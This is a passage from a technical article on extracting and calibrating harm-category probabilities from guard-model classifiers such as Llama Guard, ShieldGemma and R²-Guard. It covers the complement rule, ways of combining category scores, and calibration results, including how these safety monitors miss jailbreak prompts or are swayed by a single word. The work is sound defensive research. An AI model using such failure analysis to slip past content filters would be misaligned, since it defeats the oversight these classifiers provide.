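| Llama Guard 2 | Joint | 0.644 | 0.754 | 0.430 | 0.649 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Marginal | 0.658 | 0.824 | 0.442 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Written list | 0.701 | – | 0.418 | – |
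| Llama Guard 3 | Conditional | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.418 | 0.640 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Joint | 0.700 | 0.777 | 0.419 | 0.640 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Marginal | 0.768 | 0.906 | 0.449 | 0.805 |

Marginal probability did best in every column and also gave the highest AUC for a Llama model without safety training. AUC improved much more than F1, probably because marginal probability gives scores to categories that the written list omits. The other two methods presumably tie all of those categories at the bottom of the ranking. This would also explain why conditional probability has exactly the same F1 as the written list for both guard models.

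Praharaj and Kasundra designed every item in the synthetic test to violate at least two or three categories, so the test measures how well the scores distinguish kinds of harm, not how well they separate harmful text from harmless text. Language models wrote the items, and three language models labelled them. The dataset includes only items for which at least two of the three agreed with the intended labels, a filter that probably removed many ambiguous cases.

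BeaverTails is a useful check because it doesn't come from this process. Llama Guard 3's AUC rose on it too, from 0.640 to 0.805. But the BeaverTails categories don't match Llama Guard's, which may partly explain why F1 stayed below 0.45 with every method.

The search also needs many more model runs than generating a single list. All the paths start with the same prompt, so an efficient implementation can process the prompt once and reuse the result. Each branch still needs its own steps, however, and Praharaj and Kasundra warn that the extra computation may rule out real-time use.

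Ma and colleagues propose a method that uses less computation. The model writes one list, and each label's score is the highest probability it had at any step. In the example, S2 would get 0.10 instead of no score, although S10 would still get 1.00. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, this method raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.63 on a dataset of moral values in Reddit comments and left it at 0.39 on the emotion dataset.

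Reading only the first step would take even less computation, but it predicts the rest of the list poorly because each label changes the probabilities of the next ones. In the example, S10 has a probability of 0.2 as the first code and 0.6 as the second code when S1 comes first. On tweets labelled from a set of eleven emotions, Ma and colleagues found that the second most probable label at the first step was not the next one written in 48 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the model. When it didn't come next, it usually didn't appear at all.

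### Codes that span several tokens

Category codes usually take more than one token. For example, Llama Guard 3 writes S1 as "S" followed by "1". Praharaj and Kasundra use the probability of the last token as the conditional probability of the whole code. This works for Llama Guard 3 because the "S" is almost certain once the list has started, so the probability of the number is close to that of the whole code.

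Two-digit codes can cause errors, depending on the tokenizer. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe a version of Llama Guard for mobile phones and list the 20 output tokens it needs: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14, a line break, "S", a comma and an end marker. The number 10 is a single token, so S1 and S10 differ at the token after "S". *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) confirms that newer Llama models have a token for every number up to three digits long.

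Other model families split numbers into digits. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), 10 is two tokens in Gemma and Qwen. *Tokenization counts* (2024) lists Llama 2 among the models that tokenize each digit separately. The first Llama Guard uses Llama 2's tokenizer, but its own taxonomy has six categories, so the problem arises only if an operator supplies ten or more.

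If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the token "1" after "S" could complete S1 or begin any of S10 through S14. Suppose "1" has probability 0.8, and the token after it is "0" with probability 0.7 or a comma or end marker with probability 0.3. Then S1 has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and S10 has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Code that stops at the first digit would overstate S1 as 0.8, and code that uses only the last token would overstate S10 as 0.7.

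The search for marginal probabilities would make the first of these mistakes, because it adds to S1's total as soon as the text ends with "S1". This doesn't affect the published results, since all the models in that test use Llama 3's tokenizer. For other models, the search should count S1 only if the next token is a comma or the end of the output.

Replacing the codes with single-token labels, such as letters, avoids the problem. In *Extract class log probabilities from LLM classifier using async vLLM*, a thread on a forum for model-serving software, a user whose class names span several tokens proposes switching to such labels and retraining the model on them. Without retraining, a guard model that learned codes like S1 might handle letters less well.

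### Running the model once per category

In one-vs-all prompting, the operator puts a single category in the prompt, reads the probability that the model answers "unsafe" or "Yes", and repeats this for every category. The categories do not compete for probability, so their scores can sum to more than one. Because each prompt contains only one category, the scores are also unaffected by list position.

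Inan and colleagues used this method to evaluate Llama Guard on each category. They counted a text as positive only if it violated the category being tested, so flagging a drug recipe under the weapons category was an error. The AUPRC for user prompts ranged from 0.692 for sexual content to 0.944 for controlled substances, compared with 0.945 for the overall safe-or-unsafe decision. Some of these figures are based on very few examples, because Meta's evaluation data probably included only about 22 prompts on self-harm and 42 on weapons.

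A model can also fail to distinguish between categories. *ShieldGemma*, whose models take one harm definition per prompt, reports that GPT-4 classified 76 percent of hate speech items as harassment in the same kind of test. Some overlap is legitimate, since a text can be both, but a score that is high for almost every kind of abuse doesn't help an operator identify which kind is present. Definitions that refer to other categories can also cause errors. For example, Llama Guard may apply its catch-all category, Criminal Planning, too widely when the prompt leaves out the other five categories.

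Leaving out the other categories can also remove useful context. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the moral values in a text, either with separate prompts or all at once with a single prompt. On Reddit comments, the single prompt raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.25, depending on the value. For authority, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43.

To find out why, they tried separate prompts again, this time adding the model's answers for the other values to each one. This brought F1 up to about the level of the single prompt, so the model seems to benefit from knowing which other labels apply. Ma and colleagues found that separate prompts did worse than a written list on the Reddit comments (F1 of 0.51 against 0.59) but better on the emotion dataset (0.43 against 0.39). None of these tests used guard models, which are trained for this kind of question, so an operator should compare both methods on labelled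 examples from their own product.

### The cost of one-vs-all prompting

With fourteen categories, one-vs-all prompting takes fourteen runs. How much computation these runs need depends on the order of the prompt's parts. Most language models process text from left to right, and their internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same text, software can store the results for that text and reuse them, which is called prefix caching.

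Llama Guard's prompt puts the policy before the conversation. The policy differs between one-vs-all runs, so the model has to process the conversation again in each run. ShieldGemma's template for user prompts puts the user's text before the policy, so the runs can reuse the computation for that text. Its template for responses puts the policy between the user's question and the chatbot's reply, so the runs can reuse only the computation for the question.

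Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens and each of fourteen category descriptions has 100. Ignoring the fixed instructions and the answer, the model has to process this many tokens per conversation:

| Method | Tokens |
|---|---|
| One run with all categories, nothing stored | 2,400 |
| One run with all categories, policy stored from earlier conversations | 1,000 |
| One-vs-all, nothing stored | 15,400 |
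| One-vs-all, policy first, all fourteen policies stored | 14,000 |
| One-vs-all, conversation first, conversation stored | 2,400 |

Putting the conversation first therefore avoids most of the extra computation. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) also places the document before a yes-or-no question about one label. But diffusion models fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides, so changing the question usually changes what the model computes for the document, and simple prefix caching doesn't work.

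Moving the conversation to the start of Llama Guard's prompt would change the format used in training and could make its classifications less accurate. A safer way to save computation is to run the full taxonomy once, then use one-vs-all prompting only for conversations whose "unsafe" score exceeds a threshold. If 5 percent of conversations qualify, the average number of tokens processed per conversation in this example rises from 2,400 to 3,170. The threshold should be low because conversations that the first run wrongly scores as safe would get no category scores.

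## When is the benign probability one minus the sum of the harmful ones?

Many moderation APIs return a score for every harm category but none for "benign", and a log may contain only the category scores. An operator may then compute the benign probability as one minus the sum of the harmful ones. This complement rule is correct under two conditions.

Suppose that every text belongs to exactly one class, which is either "benign" or one of n harm categories c_1, …, c_n. The probabilities of these n + 1 classes then sum to one:

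P(benign) + P(c_1) + … + P(c_n) = 1

If every text belongs to exactly one class, either benign or one of the harmful categories, the class probabilities sum to one, so the benign probability is one minus the sum of the harmful ones. If a text can violate two categories, the harmful sum counts it twice and the benign figure comes out too low. If a harmful text can fall outside all the categories, the sum omits it and the benign figure comes out too high.

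The complement rule is exact for Llama Guard's own data because every prompt has a single label. It is less accurate when harm labels overlap, as they do in the *ShieldGemma* test set. Of that set's 4,500 examples, 2,671 are benign, so the other 1,829 are harmful. The harmful examples have 1,987 harm labels in total because 141 of them violate more than one policy. The complement rule would therefore give a benign share of 55.8 percent, while the true share is 59.4 percent.

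A developer can also make the classes mutually exclusive. To measure how varied a set of attack prompts is, *Active Attacks* (2025), a paper on automated red-teaming, assigns each prompt to one of Llama Guard 2's eleven categories or to "non-toxic", and writes the result as twelve numbers, a single 1 and eleven 0s. The non-toxic entry is always one minus the sum of the other eleven. The drawback is that a prompt about a racist assault can count as violence or hate, but not both.

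*YuFeng-XGuard* prompts the model for the "single most relevant category ID" and lists "Safe" as one of the options. After renormalising over the options, the probability of "Safe" is one minus the sum of the others.

### Two answers from the same Llama Guard output

Llama Guard has no category code for "benign", and the complement depends on which category probability the operator adds up.

Take the first-category probability, which is the probability of "unsafe" times the probability that the category comes first given "unsafe". Only one category can be first, and if the model always writes a valid code after "unsafe", the conditional probabilities sum to one:

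Σ P(c_i first) = P(unsafe) × Σ P(c_i first | unsafe) = P(unsafe)

The next-token distribution at the verdict also sums to one, so the complement is

1 − Σ P(c_i first) = 1 − P(unsafe) = P(safe) + P(off-label)

Suppose that "safe" has probability 0.30, "unsafe" 0.69 and all other tokens together 0.01. After "unsafe", the first category listed is one of three, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying these by 0.69 gives first-category probabilities of 0.345, 0.207 and 0.138, which sum to 0.69. The benign probability is then 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which exceeds the probability of "safe" by the off-label probability of 0.01.

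A category's inclusion probability is the probability that it appears anywhere in the list. If the same three categories have inclusion probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 given "unsafe", multiplying by 0.69, the probability of "unsafe", gives 0.621, 0.414 and 0.207. These sum to 1.242, so one minus the sum is −0.242, which is not a valid probability.

The result is negative because the inclusion probabilities sum to the average number of categories the model lists, counting zero when it lists none, and that average can exceed one. Here the model writes "unsafe" with probability 0.69 and then lists 1.8 categories on average, so the sum is 0.69 × 1.8 = 1.242. The complement rule should subtract only the first category listed, which would give 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. It also subtracts the average number of categories after the first, 0.69 × 0.8 = 0.552, which gives 0.31 − 0.552 = −0.242.

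A negative benign probability shows that the rule doesn't apply, but the rule can also fail when the scores sum to less than one. If "unsafe" has probability 0.40 and the conditional inclusion probabilities stay the same, the scores sum to 0.72. The rule then gives a benign probability of 0.28, which looks plausible, instead of the correct 0.60.

Setting negative values to zero doesn't help much either, because every conversation with a sum above one would then tie at a benign probability of zero, and a review team could no longer rank them. Leaving the values out of range causes problems in later calculations. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives upper limits on the error of models that judge safety, using a theorem that requires the loss on each item to lie between 0 and 1. One of the paper's two losses is the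 Brier loss, which would be 1.242² = 1.54 for a harmless text with a "harm probability" of 1.242.

A third kind of category score is the probability after "unsafe", not multiplied by the probability of "unsafe" itself. These scores sum to one, as in 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2, however unlikely "unsafe" was. Subtracting their sum from one therefore incorrectly gives a benign probability of zero for every conversation, even a harmless one.

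### Bounds when categories overlap

Inclusion probabilities still limit what the benign probability can be. Here "benign" means that none of the n categories applies:

1 − Σ P(c_i) ≤ P(benign) ≤ 1 − max P(c_i)

The left side holds because the probability that at least one category applies can't exceed the sum of the category probabilities, which counts overlaps more than once. The right side holds because at least one category applies whenever the most probable one does. If the left side is negative, the lower bound is zero.

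For the inclusion probabilities of 0.621, 0.414 and 0.207, the benign probability must lie between 0 and 0.379, and its true value is 0.31. It equals the lower bound when the categories never occur together. It equals the upper bound when every text that violates any category also violates the most probable one. A taxonomy with "self-harm" and "self-harm instructions" comes close to the second case, since instructions for self-harm are a form of self-harm.

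Knowing how often pairs of categories occur together narrows the range. In the earlier example of a threat against a religious group, the inclusion probabilities were 0.72 for violent crimes, 0.558 for hate and 0.09 for non-violent crimes, and "safe" had probability 0.10. One minus the sum of the harmful probabilities is 1 − 1.368 = −0.368. The sum counts cases with both violence and hate twice, and these have probability 0.378 + 0.090 = 0.468. Adding that back gives 0.10, the probability of "safe". If lists can contain three or more categories, the correction also needs terms for triples and larger groups.

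This correction is unnecessary with direct access to Llama Guard. The search that Praharaj and Kasundra use for inclusion probabilities starts from the verdict, so its first step gives the probability of "safe". The bounds are useful when only the category scores are available.

They also assume that all the scores come from a single probability distribution. One-vs-all prompting violates this assumption because each category has its own prompt and run. Llama Guard could give "unsafe" a probability of 0.50 with only the violence category in the prompt and 0.30 with the full taxonomy. The benign probability in the second run would then be about 0.70, above the upper bound of 0.50 implied by the first. This breaks no rule of probability, but an operator who sees many such cases has found an inconsistency in the model.

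### Sum, maximum or independence

An operator with only category scores has to choose a formula for the overall probability of harm. Besides the sum, two common choices are the maximum, which takes the highest category score, and the independence formula, 1 − Π(1 − p_i). The independence formula gives the exact probability that at least one category applies if the categories are statistically independent, meaning that knowing whether a text is violent wouldn't help predict whether it is hateful.

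Suppose that ten categories each have a score of 0.08:

| Formula | Probability of harm | Benign probability | Exact when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.80 | 0.20 | no two categories ever apply together |
| Independence | 0.57 | 0.43 | the categories are unrelated |
| Maximum | 0.08 | 0.92 | all ten apply to the same texts |

A threshold of 0.5 would block this text under the first two formulas and pass it under the third. The ten scores alone can't determine which formula applies, because they are compatible with all three rows.

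The formulas also rank texts differently. A text that scores 0.60 for one category and zero for the rest ranks below this one under the sum, at 0.60 against 0.80. It ranks slightly above this one under the independence formula, at 0.60 against 0.57, and far above it under the maximum. The choice of formula can therefore change AUPRC as well as the number of texts over a threshold.

To compare Meta's Llama Guard with APIs that return a score per category, Inan and colleagues took the highest score among the harmful categories and ignored the benign class. They reasoned that a classifier flags a text if it assigns the text to any of its own categories, whether or not that category matches the true label. The maximum fits this reasoning because it exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one category's score does. For Microsoft's Azure filter, which returns severity grades, they took the highest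 grade and tried each cutoff from 1 to 6. Google's *ShieldGemma* also uses the maximum of its harm scores as its overall score.

For separate yes-or-no scores, the maximum is a sensible default for the overall probability of harm. These scores are rarely exactly zero, even for harmless text, so adding them makes the result depend on the number of categories. With fourteen categories at 0.02 each, the sum is 0.28 and the independence formula gives 0.25, while the maximum stays at 0.02. Harm categories also tend to occur together, which pushes the true probability below the sum. But the maximum is only a lower bound on the overall probability, so it understates the risk when several unrelated categories have moderate scores.

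Applying the three formulas to the Llama Guard example, where the true probability of "unsafe" is 0.69, gives these results:

| Category scores | Sum | Independence | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-category: 0.345, 0.207, 0.138 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Inclusion: 0.621, 0.414, 0.207 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

For first-category probabilities, the sum is right and the maximum is badly wrong, because the probability of "unsafe" is divided among the categories. For inclusion probabilities, none of the formulas is exact. The independence formula overestimates the probability of "unsafe" because Llama Guard's categories are not independent, since none of them can appear when the verdict is "safe". An operator should therefore find out how a system computes its category scores before combining them.

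### Modelling how categories depend on one another

A developer can write down how the categories are related instead of assuming that they never overlap or are unrelated. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) does this with a second stage that uses logical rules to combine category scores from existing classifiers into a single probability that the text is unsafe.

The method treats each category, and "unsafe" itself, as a variable that is either 0 or 1. One assignment of values to all the variables is a "possible world". Two kinds of rule connect the variables. A direct rule links a category to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and an indirect rule links two categories, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm". Every rule j has a weight w_j, and a world μ gets the factor

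F(μ | x) = Π [p_i μ_i + (1 − p_i)(1 − μ_i)] × exp(Σ w_j · 1[μ satisfies rule j])

Here x is the text, p_i is the classifiers' score for variable i, and μ_i is that variable's value in the world. Each term of the product is p_i if the variable is 1 and 1 − p_i if it is 0, so the product would be the world's probability if the variables were independent. The exponential then multiplies the world's factor by e^w for each rule of weight w that the world satisfies, which favours worlds that satisfy the rules. The final score is the total factor of the worlds in which "unsafe" is 1, divided by the total factor of all worlds.

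For example, suppose the category "self-harm instructions" has a score of 0.4, the category "self-harm" has a score of 0.5, and the classifiers' direct score for "unsafe" is 0.4. The three rules are that instructions imply self-harm, instructions imply unsafe, and self-harm implies unsafe. Each rule has a weight of about 1.1, so satisfying it multiplies the factor by 3.

| Instructions | Self-harm | Unsafe | Product | Rules satisfied | Factor |
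|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 3 | 4.86 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 3 | 3.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 3 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 3 | 2.16 |

The four unsafe worlds total 9.36 and the four safe ones 7.20, so the probability of "unsafe" is 9.36 / 16.56 = 0.57. Combining the two category scores instead gives 0.50 by the maximum, 0.70 by the independence formula and 0.90 by the sum.

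The result is higher than the direct score of 0.4 because a text that violates a category but is safe breaks a rule. Direct rules with positive weights can only raise the score, since a world in which "unsafe" is 1 satisfies all of them. They account for most of the increase in this example, as the result would still be 0.58 without the rule that instructions imply self-harm.

The independence formula is a special case of the same model, in which the direct score for "unsafe" is 0.5, the direct rules have extremely large weights and the indirect rules are dropped. This case also needs another rule with an extremely large weight, that an unsafe text violates at least one category. R²-Guard has no such reverse rule, so it can classify a text as unsafe even if no category fits.

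Kang and Li tested R²-Guard on six datasets, using category scores from OpenAI's moderation API, Llama Guard and a smaller classifier trained on ToxicChat. R²-Guard had an average AUPRC of 0.869, compared with 0.816 for the maximum of the same classifiers' scores and 0.772 for Llama Guard alone. The gap between R²-Guard and the maximum was widest on TwinSafety, a set of difficult paired prompts that Kang and Li wrote, where R²-Guard had 0.758 and the maximum had 0.653. Llama Guard alone also did better than the maximum there, with 0.737. A likely reason is that the maximum uses the highest score even when the classifier that gave it is wrong.

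These results support modelling the dependence, but they don't isolate its effect. R²-Guard also uses a direct score for "unsafe", and the baseline was the maximum, not the sum or the independence formula. At a threshold of 0.5, R²-Guard flagged 98.7 percent of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safety measures) on average, and the maximum flagged 74.7 percent. These figures are harder to interpret because every prompt in that test was harmful, so a method that simply raised all scores would also have done well.

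The weights can come from labelled texts or from simulated scores. In the simulation, Kang and Li draw random category scores, discard combinations that contradict an indirect rule, and label an example unsafe if its highest score exceeds 0.5. Weights from simulated scores did about as well as weights from labelled texts on the two datasets used for the comparison. This is a little surprising, because the simulated labels only apply a threshold to the maximum score. The logical structure evidently adds information to the ranking that the labels do not contain.

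The number of possible worlds doubles with each variable. Fourteen categories and the verdict make 32,768 worlds, which a computer handles easily, but 28 categories and the verdict make more than 500 million. Kang and Li's faster version groups related categories into clusters and processes one cluster at a time, including the "unsafe" variable in each. Two clusters of seven categories need only 512 worlds. In their tests, this version had the same average AUPRC as the full version and took about 6 percent as long on the reasoning step.

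### What the complement wrongly counts as benign

The complement treats anything that isn't a listed harm as benign. With a text-generating classifier, that includes outputs that are not verdicts at all.

Malformed output is the most extreme case. When Inan and colleagues gave the classification task to the original Llama 2 7B, without safety training, it never produced a usable "safe" or "unsafe", and they set its AUPRC to zero. Such a model would give the category codes almost no probability, so under the complement rule every conversation would get a benign probability near 1, and the model would look like a very lenient classifier. A wrong prompt template can cause the same failure in a model that normally works.

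A refusal has a similar effect on a single conversation. Refusals are probably most common for the most harmful conversations, so one minus the sum of the harmful probabilities would be most wrong where a mistake does the most harm.

The sum can also omit categories when an API returns only the most probable tokens. Suppose a single-category prompt has fourteen harm codes and "safe", and the API returns five tokens. All five are harm codes, their probabilities total 0.70, and the lowest is 0.05. The complement is 0.30, but "safe" isn't among the five, so its probability is at most 0.05. The rest of the 0.30 belongs to the other nine harm codes or to off-label tokens. If Praharaj and Kasundra's search drops a path, the complement also counts that path's probability as benign.

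This can happen with the code in *YuFeng-XGuard-Reason*, the model card for Alibaba's guard model. The code takes the ten most probable tokens, drops those with a probability under 0.0001 (but never the top one), and reports only the built-in categories. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the chatbot refuses, but the operator's policy forbids any talk of bombs, even in a refusal. The reported scores are 0.681 for dangerous weapons, 0.0036 for terrorism and 0.1722 for safe. One minus the sum of the two harmful scores is 0.315, nearly twice the score for safe.

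The three scores leave 0.143 unaccounted for, and much of it probably went to "Prohibited and Restricted Goods", a harmful category that the operator added to the policy and that covers explosive materials. The code omits this category because it is not built in. In another example on the card, a question about where to buy herbicide, the model gives the added category 0.9314 and "safe" 0.0409. The built-in harm categories together can have at most 0.028, so one minus their sum is at least 0.97 for a text that the model almost certainly places in a forbidden category.

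Meta trained Llama Guard to label harms outside the taxonomy as "safe", so no formula applied to the output can fix this.

Some models can report an unlisted harm. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a guard model for text and images whose prompt instructs it to invent a category name of around four words if no listed category fits. The verdict is still "unsafe". Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.90, of which listed categories account for 0.20 and invented names for 0.70. Subtracting only the listed categories from one would give a benign probability of 0.80, but the "unsafe" verdict leaves at most 0.10. For a model that picks one category from a list, adding "other harm" to the list would serve the same purpose and make the classes cover every case again.

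### Reading "safe" directly, or renormalising

With access to the verdict's token probabilities, an operator can choose among three benign figures. If s is the probability of "safe" and d the off-label probability, they are:

- the probability of "safe" itself, s
- the renormalised probability, s / (1 − d)
- the complement, s + d

They are always in this order, from lowest to highest, and they are equal when d is zero. The first treats off-label probability as harmful, and the complement treats it as benign. Renormalising divides it between "safe" and "unsafe" in proportion to their probabilities.

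| Case | "safe" | "unsafe" | Off-label | Benign: "safe" token | Benign: renormalised | Benign: complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal verdict | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.31 |
| Likely refusal | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Malformed output | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.9992 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.9994 |

The choice makes no practical difference in the first row. In the other two, a filter that passes text with a benign figure above 0.5 would pass both conversations if it used the complement and block them if it used either of the other readings. When the output is malformed, reading "safe" directly blocks almost everything. Operators will notice that within minutes, but a filter that lets everything through may run for weeks before anyone checks it.

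A program can also read the probabilities of both tokens and keep them separate. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), which uses Llama Guard to score an attacking model and a defending one, counts an output as safe if "safe" has a probability above 0.5 and as unsafe if "unsafe" does. An output belongs to neither class if, for example, "safe" has a probability of 0.48, "unsafe" has 0.47 and other tokens share the remaining 0.05. A program that reports only the share of unsafe outputs would implicitly count this output as safe, but an operator could send such cases to a human reviewer instead.

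In its documentation, Meta takes the "unsafe" score from the first token and does not use the complement rule. This is the better choice whenever the verdict's probability is available, since summing the first-category probabilities takes more computation and at best gives the same number. The sum falls below the probability of "unsafe" if the model sometimes writes "unsafe" and then stops, or adds a code that isn't in the taxonomy. In the example with "unsafe" at 0.69, a 3 percent chance of such an ending after "unsafe" would lower the sum to 0.669 and raise the benign figure from 0.31 to 0.33.

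## Are the probabilities accurate?

Softmax makes a guard model's probabilities sum to one, but they may still be poorly calibrated. To check their calibration, an evaluator has to compare them with the observed frequencies in labelled conversations.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator takes the model's confidence in each verdict, which is the probability of whichever label it chose, and sorts the conversations into M bins by confidence. In each bin B_m, the evaluator compares the average confidence with the accuracy, which is the share of correct verdicts:

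ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of conversations in the bin and N is the total number. Suppose a guard model classifies 100 conversations:

| Confidence | Conversations | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.80 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.98 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

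The ECE is 0.10 × 0.00 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.18 = 0.146. Most of it comes from the last bin, where 20% of verdicts are wrong but the average confidence implies an error rate of 2%.

ECE can miss some errors because each bin mixes "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Suppose that at a confidence of 0.9, 99 percent of the "safe" verdicts are correct but only 81 percent of the "unsafe" ones. With equal numbers of each, the bin's accuracy is 0.90, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. An operator who uses the "unsafe" score should also group conversations by that score and compare it with the share of each group that is harmful.

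### Calibration of existing guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad measurement, covering nine guard models and twelve datasets. The team renormalised the probabilities of the label tokens and calculated ECE with 15 bins. They measured only the safe-or-unsafe verdict, because harm categories differ too much between models and datasets to compare directly. The table gives the average ECE for five of the models. WildGuard comes from the research institute AI2, and MD-Judge classifies only responses.

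| Model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.227 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.232 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.240 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.188 |
| MD-Judge | – | 0.114 |

Llama Guard became better calibrated on prompts from one version to the next, but not on responses. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 0.9. Many of the mistakes were harmful text classified as safe. For example, on the Aegis dataset, Llama Guard 3 missed 43.3 percent of harmful prompts and flagged only 2.4 percent of safe ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.334.

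The averages hide large differences between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.681 on HarmBench. But HarmBench is a poor test of calibration because all its prompts are harmful, so a high ECE on it mostly shows that the model misses harmful prompts. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 100 texts a 0.1 probability of being unsafe. About ten of them are harmful, and an all-harmful dataset would contain only texts like those ten. The model would label them all "safe", so every verdict would be wrong despite its 0.9 confidence.

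Later papers give very different figures for the same model. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested general-purpose and guard models on a balanced selection of items from public benchmarks. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, used 435 online comments and compared each score with the share of human raters who called the comment toxic. Together with *Safety Reconstructed*, they give these results for Llama Guard 3:

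| Test | ECE |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, prompts | 0.161 |
| Liu and colleagues, responses | 0.240 |
| Hu, six benchmarks | 0.155 |
| *Safety Reconstructed*, seven datasets | 0.095 |
| Yadav, online comments | 0.433 |

Yadav's figure is high partly because Llama Guard 3 is meant to detect violations of a specific policy, and a rude comment can be toxic without violating it. The model could barely distinguish toxic comments from others, so its confidence could hardly have been accurate. But results also differ on the same data. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.139, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 0.077. The number of bins, the prompt template and the treatment of long texts can all affect the result, so small differences between papers mean little.

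Liu and colleagues also tested adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks. Six models had an ECE between 0.349 and 0.693 on these prompts. On responses to them, all nine models had an ECE between 0.121 and 0.308. ECE was probably higher on the prompts because they differ more from the training data than the responses do. WildGuard classified the adversarial prompts well, with an F1 of 0.928, but still had an ECE of 0.349.

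Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the response. Llama Guard 3's ECE ranged from 0.171 for responses by Qwen to 0.365 for responses by Koala, an older open chatbot. The original Llama Guard had its lowest ECE, 0.105, on responses by Llama 2, which fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that guard models are trained on responses from too few chatbots. Each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the variation is probably noise. An operator who replaces the chatbot should still recheck the guard model's calibration.

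Probabilities read from a verdict token can be fairly accurate when the model is trained on the verdict alone, at least for text similar to the training data. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset, with the correct label as the only output. On the rest of that dataset, ECE fell from 0.162–0.243 to 0.035–0.053. On XSTest, which was not in the training data, the fine-tuned models had an ECE of 0.068–0.119. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict classified the moderation dataset more accurately, but their ECE there was 0.107–0.122.

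### Tests with almost no input

To find out how much of the score comes from the conversation, Liu and colleagues replaced the user's message with a single space, and then with the single word "unsafe". Neither message is harmful. The table shows the probability of "safe":

| Model | Space | The word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.755 | 0.182 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.989 | 0.835 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.905 | 0.531 |
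| WildGuard | 0.995 | 0.920 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a single word can make many guard models confidently predict "unsafe". Their results support this for three of the six models they tested: the original Llama Guard and two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guard model. The other three still favoured "safe", though Llama Guard 3 was close to undecided.

A similar test shows that the user's prompt affects the score for the chatbot's response. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to classify a blank response, the average probability of "safe" was 0.629 after safe prompts and 0.164 after harmful ones. A blank response is harmless in both cases, so the model was partly classifying the prompt.

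*Safety Reconstructed* reports a more realistic version, in which the same safe response follows either a safe prompt or a harmful one. The harmful prompt raised the probability of "unsafe" by 0.206 for Llama Guard 3 and by 0.386 for Qwen3Guard. For ShieldGemma, which has separate templates for prompts and responses, the increase was 0.008. This error matters most when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, because the guard model may then block the refusal.

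### Three ways to correct the probabilities

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that leave the guard model itself unchanged. The first, temperature scaling, divides every label's logit by a number T before softmax:

p̂_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With two labels, the "unsafe" score at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^−(z_unsafe − z_safe)/T). If the "unsafe" logit is 4 higher than the "safe" logit, the score is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. The operator chooses the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out examples. Like ShieldGemma's temperature, T doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

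Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The operator runs the guard model on an input without content, such as a space, and divides each label's probability by the probability it had there. Renormalising gives

p̂(y | x) = [p(y | x) / p(y | space)] / Σ [p(y′ | x) / p(y′ | space)]

where x is the conversation, y is a label and the sum runs over both labels. The idea is that an input without content should get 0.5 for each label, and that any difference is a bias of the model or its prompt.

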